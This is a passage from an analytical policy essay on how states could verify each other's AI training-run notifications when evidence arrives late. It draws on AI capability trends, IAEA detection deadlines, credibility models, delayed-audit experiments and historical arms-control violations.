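Old evidence also loses value because AI improves quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, which tests what AI models can do, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the time horizons of AI models are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, 32-fold in 18 months and 100-fold in two years. If the receiving state learns today that its rival had a model with a three-hour horizon a year ago, the rival may since have trained one with a 30-hour horizon.

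A tenfold longer time horizon does not make a model ten times as dangerous. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. Models do worse on messier work. The same multiple can also represent very different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so a tenfold rise now reflects more progress than it did then.

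The growth rate of AI time horizons seems to be more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), finds that allowing for uncertainty about how long humans need for each task changes the doubling times by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of 10 per cent in the doubling time would put yearly growth between eightfold and thirteenfold.

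Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that models perform very differently on real work inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. The tenfold figure is therefore a better guide to self-contained tasks, including some kinds of hacking, than to long projects with unclear goals.

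Progress may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. If progress doubles in speed, six-month-old evidence is as out of date as year-old evidence used to be.

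The receiving state can correct for some of this, because its own developers are also improving and it mostly cares about the gap between the two countries. If the two were level a year ago and both double their time horizons every 3.6 months, they are still level. If the rival's horizons double every three months, they are 1.6 times as long as the receiving state's after one year and 2.5 times as long after two. If they double every 1.8 months, they are ten times as long after one year. The receiving state cannot detect such a speedup from evidence that predates it, and a state that had found a way to speed up its research would have good reason to keep it secret.

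### Evidence in time to respond

Late exposure protects the receiving state only if that state can still act on what it learns. The exposure lag plus the response time must therefore be shorter than the time the rival needs to gain, through concealment, an advantage that the receiving state cannot offset. In the earlier water company example, 260 days is short enough if the rival would need a year to turn the weakness into a lasting advantage, but too long if it would need six months.

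Exposure lags vary, so the receiving state also has to estimate how likely the evidence is to arrive in time. Suppose the rival would gain a lasting advantage after twelve months and the receiving state needs four months to respond, so the evidence has to arrive within eight. The chance of that is 74 per cent if secrets take an average of six months to surface, and 28 per cent if they take an average of 24. If four in ten secrets never surface, the chances fall to 44 and 17 per cent. Even if every secret eventually surfaced, the average lag would have to be no more than about three and a half months for a 90 per cent chance.

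The receiving state has little control over the exposure lag, but it can prepare to respond faster. Cutting the response time from four months to one raises the chance of responding in time from 74 to 84 per cent with the shorter average lag, and from 28 to 37 per cent with the longer one.

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar standard for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. It aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a state to make one bomb, in time. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives this quantity for each material, the time needed to convert the material into bomb parts, and a deadline for detection.

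| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for pure compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for pure compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

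*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* sets out the assumptions behind these deadlines. Inspectors assume that the state already has every facility it needs, has practised the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the other parts of the bomb. Detection should then take about as long as conversion. For AI, a government could likewise assume that its rival has the chips, the engineers and a plan for using the model, and lacks only the model.

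The nuclear standard is more lenient than the test for late exposure. For plutonium metal, the one-month deadline is longer than the conversion time, so inspectors could meet it and still find the diversion after the bomb parts were finished. The deadlines also don't include time for other governments to respond. If inspectors report a diversion on the last day of conversion, those governments have no time to stop the state from making its bomb parts.

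Krieger and Avenhaus (2018), in *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, work out what deterrence requires when detection after a critical time carries no penalty. A violator loses b if inspectors catch it in time and gains d otherwise. A state therefore obeys the rules if the chance of timely detection is at least d/(b + d). If the chance is 28 per cent, as in the example above, a state obeys only if it would lose at least two and a half times as much from timely detection as it hopes to gain from a violation. This condition is much stricter than the one in the earlier calculation of deterrence, in which even late exposure brought a penalty.

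The IAEA may accept longer detection times in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Similarly, if a state receiving AI notifications had good evidence that its rival has no hidden data centres, it could concentrate on the known ones and wait longer to confirm each notification.

The amounts and deadlines are harder to transfer to AI. The quantity of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, but Daley points out that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a reporting threshold based on training compute becomes outdated. AI may also have no equivalent of conversion time, because a state can copy a model and start using it the day training ends. Daley argues that a system which detects a forbidden run only after that point "provides information, not a warning". He wants chips or data centres to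 supply evidence during training, and a quick procedure for challenging a suspicious run.

Late evidence can therefore pass the test mainly where the consequences of concealment build up slowly. A state that learns after eight months about a flaw in a rival's safety procedures may still have time to correct the same flaw at home, but a model that can break into its power grid may already have been used in an attack by then.

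### A record of confirmed reports

Over several years, late evidence will confirm many notifications, and the receiving state may start to trust new ones before anyone can check them. The economist Joel Sobel analysed this kind of trust in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). In each round of his model, a sender knows something that matters to a receiver and reports on it. The receiver does not know whether the sender is a friend, who wants the same outcome, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. After acting on each report, the receiver finds out whether it was true.

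A friendly sender tells the truth, and a hostile one often does too, because a discovered lie would end its credibility and its chance to deceive the receiver later. The hostile sender gives up small advantages in the early rounds and lies when enough is at stake.

A record of true reports proves little about a sender that lies only when something exceptional is at stake. Suppose the receiving state initially sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival is an enemy. If enemies lied at random in one report out of ten, 24 confirmed reports would reduce that chance to about 3 per cent. If enemies lie only when the stakes are exceptional, the same number of confirmed reports about ordinary training runs would leave it at 30 per cent.

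An enemy can gain by waiting a long time before it lies. Suppose a lie about an ordinary run is worth 1, a lie about a decisive run is worth 50, and there is a 5 per cent chance each month that a decisive run occurs. For a state that discounts the future by 2 per cent a month, the prospect of lying about a decisive run is worth about 35 today (before subtracting what it loses by reporting truthfully in the meantime), so it will not sacrifice its credibility by lying about an ordinary run.

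In Sobel's model, the receiver learns the truth after every round, so an enemy can lie successfully only once. If states report monthly and confirmation takes a year, an enemy can send twelve false notifications before evidence contradicts the first. The receiving state always relies on a record that is a year old, and the other government may have changed its plans since then.

The receiving state should therefore give more weight to reports that the sender had strong reasons to falsify. Suppose a friend would always report an embarrassing accident and an enemy would do so only one time in five. If the receiver thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the sender was an enemy, a single confirmed report of such an accident would cut that to 8 per cent. It would take about 15 confirmed routine reports to have the same effect if enemies lied at random in one report out of ten. States could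 also ask for reports at several stages of each large training run. An enemy hiding a decisive run would then have to start lying before it knew what the run would produce, and each further false report would be another record that later evidence could contradict.

### Transparency and security

If evidence arrives too late, the receiving state can ask for inspections or live data from the rival's data centres. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that such access often reveals too much. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. Even voluntary reports can let a rival infer things the reporting state meant to keep secret.

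In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. For an agreement to work, monitoring must be good enough to make secret arming unattractive, which they call the transparency requirement. Under the security requirement, monitoring must not give the monitoring state such a military advantage that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If the least monitoring that satisfies the first requirement is more than the second allows, no agreement is possible.

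Suppose that each attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability a, in which case it becomes public. Monitoring detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. If the future counts almost as much as the present, the monitored state complies when

[a + τ(1 − a)] × S ≥ a × G − k

Here S is what the two sides gain from the agreement compared with a breakdown, and G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than after being caught and punished. With S = 10, G = 50, k = 1 and a 10 per cent chance of success each month, monitoring has to detect at least a third of attempts each month. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, it has to detect about 88 per cent. For comparison, a secret has about a 15 per cent chance of surfacing each month if secrets take six months on average to surface, and 4 per cent if they take 24.

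Coe and Vaynman also argue that if monitoring exposed no other secrets, two states could always reach an agreement, however quickly one could arm and however slowly the other could respond. This seems to contradict the test in the previous section. Their reasoning is that perfect monitoring would leave the slower state no worse off than without an agreement, and both states would save the cost of an arms race. But this depends on discovering a violation at once. While evidence is delayed, a state that trusts the notification may put off preparations it would otherwise have made. It can avoid that loss by preparing as if it had not been notified, but then the notification is of little use to it.

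Iraq in the 1990s is an example of this dilemma. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it had earlier concealed most of its biological weapons programme, which was discovered only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. American intelligence agencies knew how well Iraq could hide things, so the lack of evidence for continuing programmes did not reassure them. In the formula for suspicion, their view corresponds to a u close to 1, and when u = 1 no amount of silence lowers suspicion.

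AI raises the same problem, because data centres often serve several purposes. Daley notes that one cluster of chips may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Someone checking the size of a training run there could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Even assessors invited by a company may be unable to publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other developers speed up their work. A government would probably be at least as cautious towards a foreign rival.

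Late revelation avoids part of this trade-off when the evidence comes from a released model or a victim abroad, because nobody has to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman find that agreements without inspectors can work if a state's own monitoring is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. They also find that most Cold War arms control agreements covered weapons each side could monitor by itself.

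States could also agree to open their records after a delay, when the contents might be less sensitive. Time horizons, the length of tasks that AI models can complete, are growing tenfold in a year, so the size and capabilities of last year's model are a poor guide to what its developer can do now. But a record that is too old to help a rival plan an attack is usually also too old to show that the rival is safe today.

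The delay helps more with information that stays useful to the receiving state after it stops being sensitive. Whether a government told the truth about a training run two years ago still affects how far its rival should trust it, even when the model is obsolete. To make the later check possible, the notifying state could hand over a sealed commitment at the time of the run, a short cryptographic fingerprint that later proves nobody has altered the record. This would help deter false notifications and build a record of honesty, but the receiving state would still have to wait to learn whether a notification was true.

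Other information stays sensitive for much longer. A data centre's location does not change when its owner replaces the chips, and a training method may remain valuable through several generations of models. Daley adds that a state must consider what its rival could infer from stored data with future AI systems. A list of dates and chip failures that seems harmless today might later reveal how a laboratory plans its experiments or how reliable a country's computing network is. States that open old records would therefore do better to release only the facts needed to check a notification, such as the date and size of a training run, and keep the detailed logs closed.

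## Experiments and field studies on delayed checking

The calculations so far assume that a government weighs a distant penalty as a careful investor would. Nobody can test this by experimenting on governments, but researchers have studied taxpayers, company managers and drivers who had to wait to learn whether anyone would check or punish them. In some of these studies, the wait made people more honest.

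### Waiting for a tax audit

In most tax experiments, participants learn straight away whether they face an audit, although real taxpayers may wait years. Muehlbacher, Mittone and colleagues (2012) tried a longer wait in *Uncertainty resolution in tax experiments*. At the University of Trento in Italy, 52 students each earned €20 by solving crossword puzzles and owed €6 of it in tax. They put whatever they chose to pay in an envelope, and an experimenter threw a die that gave each envelope a one-in-six chance of an audit. Audited students who had underpaid owed the missing tax plus a fine of twice that amount. The experimenter threw the die for 25 students as they left the room, while the other 27 had to come back three weeks later for the throw.

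Of the students who had to wait to find out, 59 per cent paid in full, compared with 28 per cent of those who found out at once. Even among the students who cheated, those who had to wait paid more, with a median of €4 compared with €0.

In both groups, a student who paid nothing saved €6 five times out of six and otherwise ended up €12 worse off than an honest one, for an average gain of €3. Anyone who discounts the future should find a fine in three weeks slightly less worrying than a fine today, so the formula for T*, the longest exposure lag that still deters, would predict slightly more cheating with the delay. Muehlbacher and colleagues think dread outweighed discounting. People often prefer to get unpleasant things over with, and the students could not bring the throw forward, so they could only avoid three weeks of worry by paying.

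With so few students, the true difference between the groups could plausibly be from 6 to 57 percentage points. Muehlbacher and colleagues also point out that they told the students the exact date of the throw, which may have kept it on their minds more than a real audit would.

Kogler, Mittone and Kirchler (2016), in *Delayed feedback on tax audits affects compliance and fairness perceptions*, found a similar effect with a much shorter delay. In Vienna, 126 students paid tax in 22 rounds, knowing that each round carried about a 15 per cent chance of an audit and that anyone caught cheating would owe the unpaid tax plus a fine of the same amount. One group learned the audit result after every round, and the other learned all the results after the last round. The group that had to wait paid 69 per cent of the tax it owed, compared with 51 per cent for the other group. A session lasted about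 half an hour, so dread can hardly explain much of the difference.

Kogler and colleagues suggest that the students judged the odds differently. People who only read that something has a 15 per cent chance tend to act as if it were more likely, but people who repeatedly see it fail to happen begin to disregard that chance. The researchers placed the audits in rounds 3, 12 and 21, so students with immediate results twice went eight rounds without one. Those students' payments fell as the session went on, which accounts for most of the gap. In a later questionnaire, the students who had waited for their results rated the chance of detection and the severity of the fines higher, although everyone had received the same information. The gap in payments also remained when the researchers left out the rounds just after each audit, when people tend to cheat more.

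If this explanation is right, the effect may not last long for AI notifications. The students in the delayed group made all 22 choices before they saw any results. A government that reports every month and expects exposure after a year would start to see the results of its early reports in month thirteen, with many more reports still to send. If its first few secrets stayed hidden, it would learn that exposure is rare, just as the students with immediate results did. Kogler and colleagues acknowledge that people's behaviour could change considerably once the delayed results arrive.

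Students in the delayed group also rated the experiment's tax authorities as less fair, at 4.7 out of 9 compared with 6.4 in the other group, and were more tolerant of cheating on real taxes. A receiving state that collected evidence for a year before raising it might similarly look as if it had been setting a trap.

A later experiment in Costa Rica found a much smaller effect. Mora-Esquivel, Arzadun and Solís (2022), in *Delayed Feedback, Regulatory Fit and Goal Framing Effects on Tax Compliance*, had 186 students play 21 rounds with the same 15 per cent chance of an audit, this time drawn at random. Withholding audit results until the end raised payments by six or seven percentage points, but the effect was clearly distinguishable from chance in only one of three statistical models of the whole session. However, the gap was close to zero at the start and grew by about 0.4 points a round,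 which fits the idea that the students with immediate results gradually stopped worrying about audits.

In all three experiments, participants learned they had been caught at the same time as they were fined. A government, however, could learn that its rival has found it out long before any sanctions begin. *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, 2021) separately varied how long people waited to learn whether they had been caught and how long they waited to be punished. An earlier version of the paper describes a U-shaped result, in which people cheated less when detection and punishment were immediate, or when they remained uncertain for long enough, than with delays in between. A government that knows it has been caught but has not yet been punished can prepare excuses and find other suppliers, while one that doesn't know has to keep worrying.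 A receiving state might therefore do better not to reveal what it has discovered until it is ready to act.

Laboratory results of this kind call for some caution. Muehlbacher and Kirchler (2016), in *Taxperiments*, review the common criticism that the control that makes an experiment reliable also makes it unlike real life. *Tax compliance after an audit* (2022) points out that in the standard tax experiment the authority cannot use what it learns about a participant to decide whom to audit next, whereas real tax authorities can. Similarly, a receiving state that caught its rival in one false notification would examine all the others more closely. In this respect, the experiments may understate the deterrent effect of exposure.

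### Forecasts that audited accounts will confirm

Company managers face a longer wait before being checked than the students did. Many publish earnings forecasts well before the accounts are ready. Investors cannot check a forecast when it appears, and a manager who wants to push up the share price has a reason to exaggerate. Months later the company publishes independently audited accounts, and anyone can compare the forecast with them.

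Under the confirmation hypothesis in accounting research, reliable accounts make managers more truthful in their forecasts, so investors can believe the forecasts before the accounts arrive. The accounts may then contain little news, because investors already know roughly what to expect, but the forecasts would have been less useful without them. A notification is much like one of these forecasts if a later model release will confirm or contradict it.

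Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2012), in *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure as complements*, tested the hypothesis on American companies. They could not directly observe how thoroughly auditors had checked each company, so they estimated it from the part of the audit fee that the company's size and other characteristics did not explain. Companies that committed to higher fees published forecasts more often, and their forecasts were more specific, timely and accurate. Their share prices also moved more when a forecast came out, which suggests that investors found it more credible.

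This pattern does not prove that the audits made managers honest. Companies choose how much auditing to pay for, and honest managers or demanding investors might lead a company both to buy a thorough audit and to publish careful forecasts. The causation could also run the other way, if auditors charge more to companies that forecast a lot. Krishnan, Pevzner and Sengupta (2012), in *How do auditors view managers' disclosure strategy?*, found that companies with more numerous and more precise forecasts pay higher fees. Higher fees also may not buy better audits, since the evidence on that is mixed, according to Moon, Shipman and colleagues (2018), in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?*. Ball and colleagues tried to allow for companies' choices with a statistical model of what determines audit fees, but this works only if the model includes everything that affects both fees and forecasts.

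The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 provided a better test, because it forced Andersen's clients to find new auditors. Earlier research had found that the new auditors were stricter. Frankel, Kalay and colleagues (2017), in *Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure*, compared these companies with clients of other auditors, before and after the change. Relative to the other companies, the former Andersen clients increased the number of forecasts they issued by 13 per cent of the sample average, and the precision of those forecasts by 14 per cent. Investors reacted more strongly to the forecasts, and the companies released bad news sooner.

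The changes in forecasting were concentrated among older companies, which had probably found it hardest to leave Andersen by choice. Former Andersen clients may also have wanted to win back investors after the scandal at Enron, another Andersen client. Frankel and colleagues reply that their figures for the period before the switch already include the immediate reaction to Enron. The study is still the best evidence here that a more reliable future check improves what people say today, though the improvement is moderate.

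Stricter checking can also make people say less. *Audit quality and attributes of management earnings forecasts* found that clients of the five largest auditors issued less precise forecasts, which had larger errors and tended to be too low. It attributes this to managers acting strategically when they expect a stringent audit. A government that expects late exposure could likewise report "a large training run this spring", which later evidence would not contradict, instead of giving a date and a figure for training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model). To benefit from late evidence, the two states would have to agree on a form that requires numbers.

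Ball and colleagues warn against extending their result to other kinds of disclosure, because audited accounts report the same figure that an earnings forecast predicts, and few other statements can be checked so directly. Among AI notifications, the date and size of a training run are most like an earnings forecast. A statement that a model has no dangerous capabilities is much less like one, because the released version may include safeguards added after the notification was sent.

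Some evidence suggests that checks on one subject lend credibility to statements on another. Chen, Srinidhi and colleagues (2016), in *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure of corporate social responsibility (CSR) reports*, found that companies with higher audit fees were more likely to publish separate reports on their social and environmental conduct, which financial accounts barely cover. But the study relies on audit fees, which have the problems already described, and a company that publishes more reports isn't necessarily publishing truer ones. Sobel's theory of credibility raises a further difficulty for states, because a hostile sender has good reason to be accurate about what its rival can check.

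### How quickly punishment has to follow

Criminologists divide the threat of punishment into certainty, severity and speed, which correspond to p, L and T in the earlier formula. Nagin and Pogarsky (2001), in *Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats*, surveyed 252 students at the University of Arizona about drinking and driving. Certainty and severity predicted whether the students would offend, but speed did not, and certainty was a far more robust deterrent than severity.

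The formula gives certainty and severity equal weight. If officials resemble these students, though, raising the chance of exposure would deter better than raising the penalty by the same proportion. A receiving state should then try to raise that chance before it threatens heavier penalties.

The result for speed of punishment is less reassuring when applied to concealed training runs, because the gains from a concealed run grow the longer checking is delayed. A drunk driver gets the whole benefit of the offence in one evening, however long the court takes.

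The benefit of speeding up exposure also depends on how people discount delayed penalties. *Hyperbolic Time Discounting, Offender Time Preferences and Deterrence* asked 478 undergraduates about a hypothetical drunk-driving case, with consequences arriving at various times from "tonight" to ten years later. Their answers implied hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a loss falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. The usual formula for the weight of a loss t months away is 1 / (1 + kt), which replaces the e^(−rt) used earlier.

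An official who discounts hyperbolically (k = 0.1) and one who discounts at a constant rate can both count a loss six months away at about 63 per cent of its full size.

| Months until the loss | Hyperbolic | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63% | 63% |
| 12 | 45% | 39% |
| 18 | 36% | 24% |
| 24 | 29% | 15% |

The hyperbolic official still takes a penalty two years away fairly seriously. But moving exposure from month 24 to month 18 increases the weight this official gives the penalty by only about a fifth, compared with three-fifths for the other official. Most of the benefit of the earlier exposure would then come from ending the gains sooner.

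Nagin and Pogarsky (2004), in *Time and Punishment*, used survey data on 6,504 American adolescents to distinguish those who valued the future less (discounting) from those who failed to consider it (poor impulse control). Discounting was the better predictor of property crime, and only poor impulse control predicted violence. A false notification takes planning and several people's cooperation, so it resembles theft more than a fight, and the prospect of a late penalty should at least enter into the decision.

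*Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024) is a large field study of delay in speeding tickets, based on records from automated speed cameras. When the cameras first came into use, administrative problems delayed tickets by up to three months. Later, the researchers had the system randomly assign tickets to quick or slow processing. An earlier version of the study describes data on about 48,000 ticketed cars over almost four years.

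Drivers slowed down as soon as they received a ticket and kept to lower speeds afterwards, but Dušek and Traxler detected no robust difference between drivers whose tickets came quickly and those whose tickets came late. The scholars they surveyed had expected the delay to matter. In a 2017 version of the study, Dušek and Traxler had reported that tickets arriving within a month had more than twice the effect of later ones, but the fuller analysis did not support this.

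The study measures how people behave after a punishment, whereas a receiving state mainly wants to deter its rival beforehand. It suggests that an old violation is still worth confronting, since a late response can change later conduct as much as a prompt one. Delay still does harm, because a driver who slows down only when the ticket arrives keeps speeding until then.

### From people and companies to governments

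The tax experiments probably apply least to states. If dread kept the students in Trento honest, it did so partly because they could not change the date of the throw. A government can reduce its worry without telling the truth, by asking a developer to withhold a model or delete its records. A minister whose name is on a false notification may also dread exposure, but a ministry cannot, and officials can pass a decision around until nobody feels responsible for it. States could restore some of the personal risk by having a named official sign each notification, much as chief executives of American listed companies must certify their companies' accounts.

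The evidence in these studies is also better than a receiving state can expect. Counting the money in an envelope shows whether the amount is right. Real auditors miss a good deal of fraud, but accounts are published on a known date and include the actual figure to compare with the manager's forecast. An AI developer chooses when to release a model, and experts may disagree about when it was trained.

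Doubtful evidence shortens T*, the longest delay that still deters concealment. Suppose a concealed training run has a 60 per cent chance of being revealed later, and the receiving state would act on every revelation. With the earlier penalty of 20 months' gain and a discount rate of 2 per cent a month, T* is about eleven months. If only half of the revelations are clear enough to act on, T* falls to less than six months.

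The absence of a court matters more for some penalties than for others. In the tax experiments, the experimenter collected the fine. Dušek and Traxler found that even under a working legal system, the rate of on-time payment fell by 7 to 9 per cent when drivers' tickets were sent four or more weeks after the offence. Between two states, nobody could force the notifying state to pay compensation for a false notification. A receiving state should therefore rely on penalties it can impose alone, such as export restrictions or ending its own notifications.

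Investors can already impose this kind of penalty without going to court, by ignoring a manager's next forecast. Ball and colleagues and Frankel and colleagues both checked whether the risk of lawsuits explained their results and concluded that it did not, although every company they studied was subject to American securities law. Among the Arizona students, the non-legal consequences of a conviction appeared to deter at least as much as the legal ones.

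Governments care about their reputations too, but exposure does not always damage them with the people who matter most to them. A leader caught misleading a foreign rival may become more popular at home, whereas a manager caught misleading investors loses the confidence of the people who fund the company.

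## Arms control declarations exposed years later

Governments have made false declarations about their weapons for at least a century. Some were exposed within weeks and others after more than ten years. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) compares four long-running violations, by Germany between the world wars, the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea. The table covers these and several others. Where the hidden activity began before the state had to declare it, the time to exposure is counted from the false declaration or from the start of the treaty.

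| Case | Declared | Hidden | Exposure lag | Route | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Versailles Treaty | Small army without tanks or aircraft | Military cooperation with the Soviet Union | About 4 years (1922–1926) | Speech by a German politician | None; inspectors left a month later |
| Soviet biological weapons | No weapons programme | Large weapons programme | 14 years (1975–1989) | Defector | Russia admitted inheriting the programme but has not documented its end |
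| Krasnoyarsk radar | Space-tracking station | Early-warning radar in a forbidden place | 1–2 years (to 1983) | Satellites | Moscow agreed to dismantle it in 1989 |
| Soviet SS-23 missiles | Full list of missiles | 72 missiles in allied countries | About 2 years (1987–1990) | East German announcement | US finding of bad faith |
| Iraq, nuclear | No programme | Uranium enrichment | 2 months (1991) | Inspectors with an intelligence tip | Iraq admitted enrichment |
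| Iraq, biological | No programme | Production and weapons | Over 4 years (1991–1995) | Inspectors, then a defector | Sanctions stayed; tougher inspections |
| North Korea, plutonium | About 90 grams | An estimated 7–14 kg | Under 9 months (1992–1993) | Inspectors' samples | Referral to the UN; temporary freeze |
| South Africa | Stock of enriched uranium | Six dismantled bombs | 17 months (1991–1993) | The government itself | Inspectors confirmed the declaration |
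| Russian cruise missile | Compliance with a ban | Flight tests | Up to 5 years (2008–2013) | US intelligence | The US left the treaty in 2019 |

### Residue, access and insiders

North Korea's false declaration was exposed in less than nine months because chemists can tell when plutonium was extracted. In May 1992 the country told the IAEA that it had extracted about 90 grams from reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, describe how inspectors took samples from waste and from glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle radioactive material. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Extraction removes any existing americium, so the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 shows when the extraction took place. By 1992, about 5 per cent of the plutonium-241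 extracted in 1991 would have decayed, compared with 9 per cent for 1990 and 14 per cent for 1989.

The samples suggested that North Korea had extracted plutonium in three operations between 1989 and 1991. IAEA officials estimated that it had extracted 7 to 14 kilograms, roughly 80 to 160 times what it had declared. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb, that was enough for between slightly less than one bomb and almost two. Inspectors asked to visit two waste sites to determine the amount, and North Korea refused. The samples proved the declaration false but did not show how much plutonium was missing, which mattered most to the country's neighbours.

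The Soviet Union's Krasnoyarsk radar was too big to hide, with buildings 150 metres long and up to 80 metres high. American intelligence still seems to have needed a year or more to find it, perhaps because nobody had a reason to search that part of Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of each country, facing outwards, to make it harder for either side to build a nationwide missile defence. This one was 700 kilometres from the nearest border. During the treaty negotiations the United States had asked for advance notice of large new radars, and the Soviet Union had refused.

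Iraq is the cleanest comparison because its government told two lies at the same time. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. On 18 April 1991, Iraq declared that it had no nuclear or biological weapons programme. In June, a tip from American intelligence led inspectors to trucks loaded with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. The inspectors took photographs until Iraqi guards fired into the air.

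Iraq's lie about its biological weapons lasted until 1995. Growing germs for weapons takes equipment and materials that vaccine makers also use, so there was much less to recognise in satellite images or on visits. Inspectors made headway by asking what had happened to growth medium that Iraq had imported. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents but denied having put them into weapons. It dropped that denial after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in August.

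A legal right to inspect was of little use without surprise. The Versailles Treaty, which disarmed Germany after the First World War, let Allied inspectors go anywhere at any time. But there were too few inspectors, and a German liaison committee under a general who opposed the treaty blocked or delayed their visits. Staff at the sites usually knew about surprise inspections in advance. Iraq later set up a similar organisation to track inspectors, and bribed some inspectors to reveal planned visits.

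The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate, so exposing a violation could depend on someone deciding to talk. Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, recounts that from 1984 onwards the US government accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention. Detailed knowledge of the Soviet programme came from two senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who moved to the United States in 1992.

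Such allegations can stay unconfirmed for a long time. In its 1993 compliance report, the US government said it did not have enough information to judge published claims that Moscow had developed a new nerve agent. In 2018, Russia used a novichok, a nerve agent from the same family, in an attempted assassination in Britain.

Foreign governments can also be insiders who expose an incomplete declaration. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the Soviet Union to list and destroy a whole class of missiles. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) describes how the list left out 72 SS-23 missiles that Moscow had transferred to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The United States learned of them only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was scrapping its share. The Berlin Wall had fallen a few months earlier, and East Germany's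 new leaders had little reason to protect a Soviet secret.

### What the violators expected

The Soviet leadership approved the Krasnoyarsk radar expecting the United States to find it soon after construction began. According to Koch and colleagues, the leadership assumed that Washington would treat the radar as a minor technical violation. Building at Krasnoyarsk also avoided the permafrost at Norilsk, in the far north, where the radar would have been legal. In the earlier calculation's terms, the chance of exposure was close to one, but the expected penalty was too small to deter the Soviet Union.

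German officers and arms makers in the 1920s thought that they could hide much of their work, and that the Allies could do little worse to them than the treaty already had, short of military occupation. When the Allies threatened occupation in 1920, Germany quickly met most of their demands, and a similar threat worked in 1921. Otherwise, inspections affected how Germany broke the treaty more than whether it did. Pilots trained in the Soviet Union, shipbuilders developed submarines in the Netherlands, and the arms company Krupp designed tanks that it called tractors. After the inspectors left in 1927, Krupp moved its secret design office back to its main works in Essen. The risk of a visit had probably made rearmament slower and more awkward.

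Saddam Hussein seems to have believed that appearing to cooperate would persuade the UN to lift sanctions. Iraq's conduct changed most when exposure was certain and close. After Kamel fled, Iraqi officials hurried to hand over information they expected him to reveal, and blamed him for hiding it.

Fear of exposure may also have prevented one violation. In 1990 a foreigner, whom unofficial sources identify as the Pakistani nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan, offered Iraq help designing a bomb. Iraq later said it had turned the offer down because of the risk of exposure, and the IAEA found nothing to contradict this.

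North Korea had camouflaged its waste sites, so it presumably expected people to look for evidence. It probably did not expect inspectors to be able to date the plutonium from samples, because it declared that it had separated plutonium only once. Exposure did not end its interest in a bomb. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium plants, and IAEA inspectors monitored the frozen sites but could not search elsewhere. Its next secret programme, which came to light in 2002, enriched uranium where the inspectors could not look.

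### What exposure led to

Exposure sometimes had almost no consequences. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, told parliament about the army's evasions of the Treaty of Versailles, including its secret cooperation with the Soviet Union. The Allies had known about most of the other evasions for years. They wanted better relations with Germany and ended their inspections a month later with many questions unresolved.

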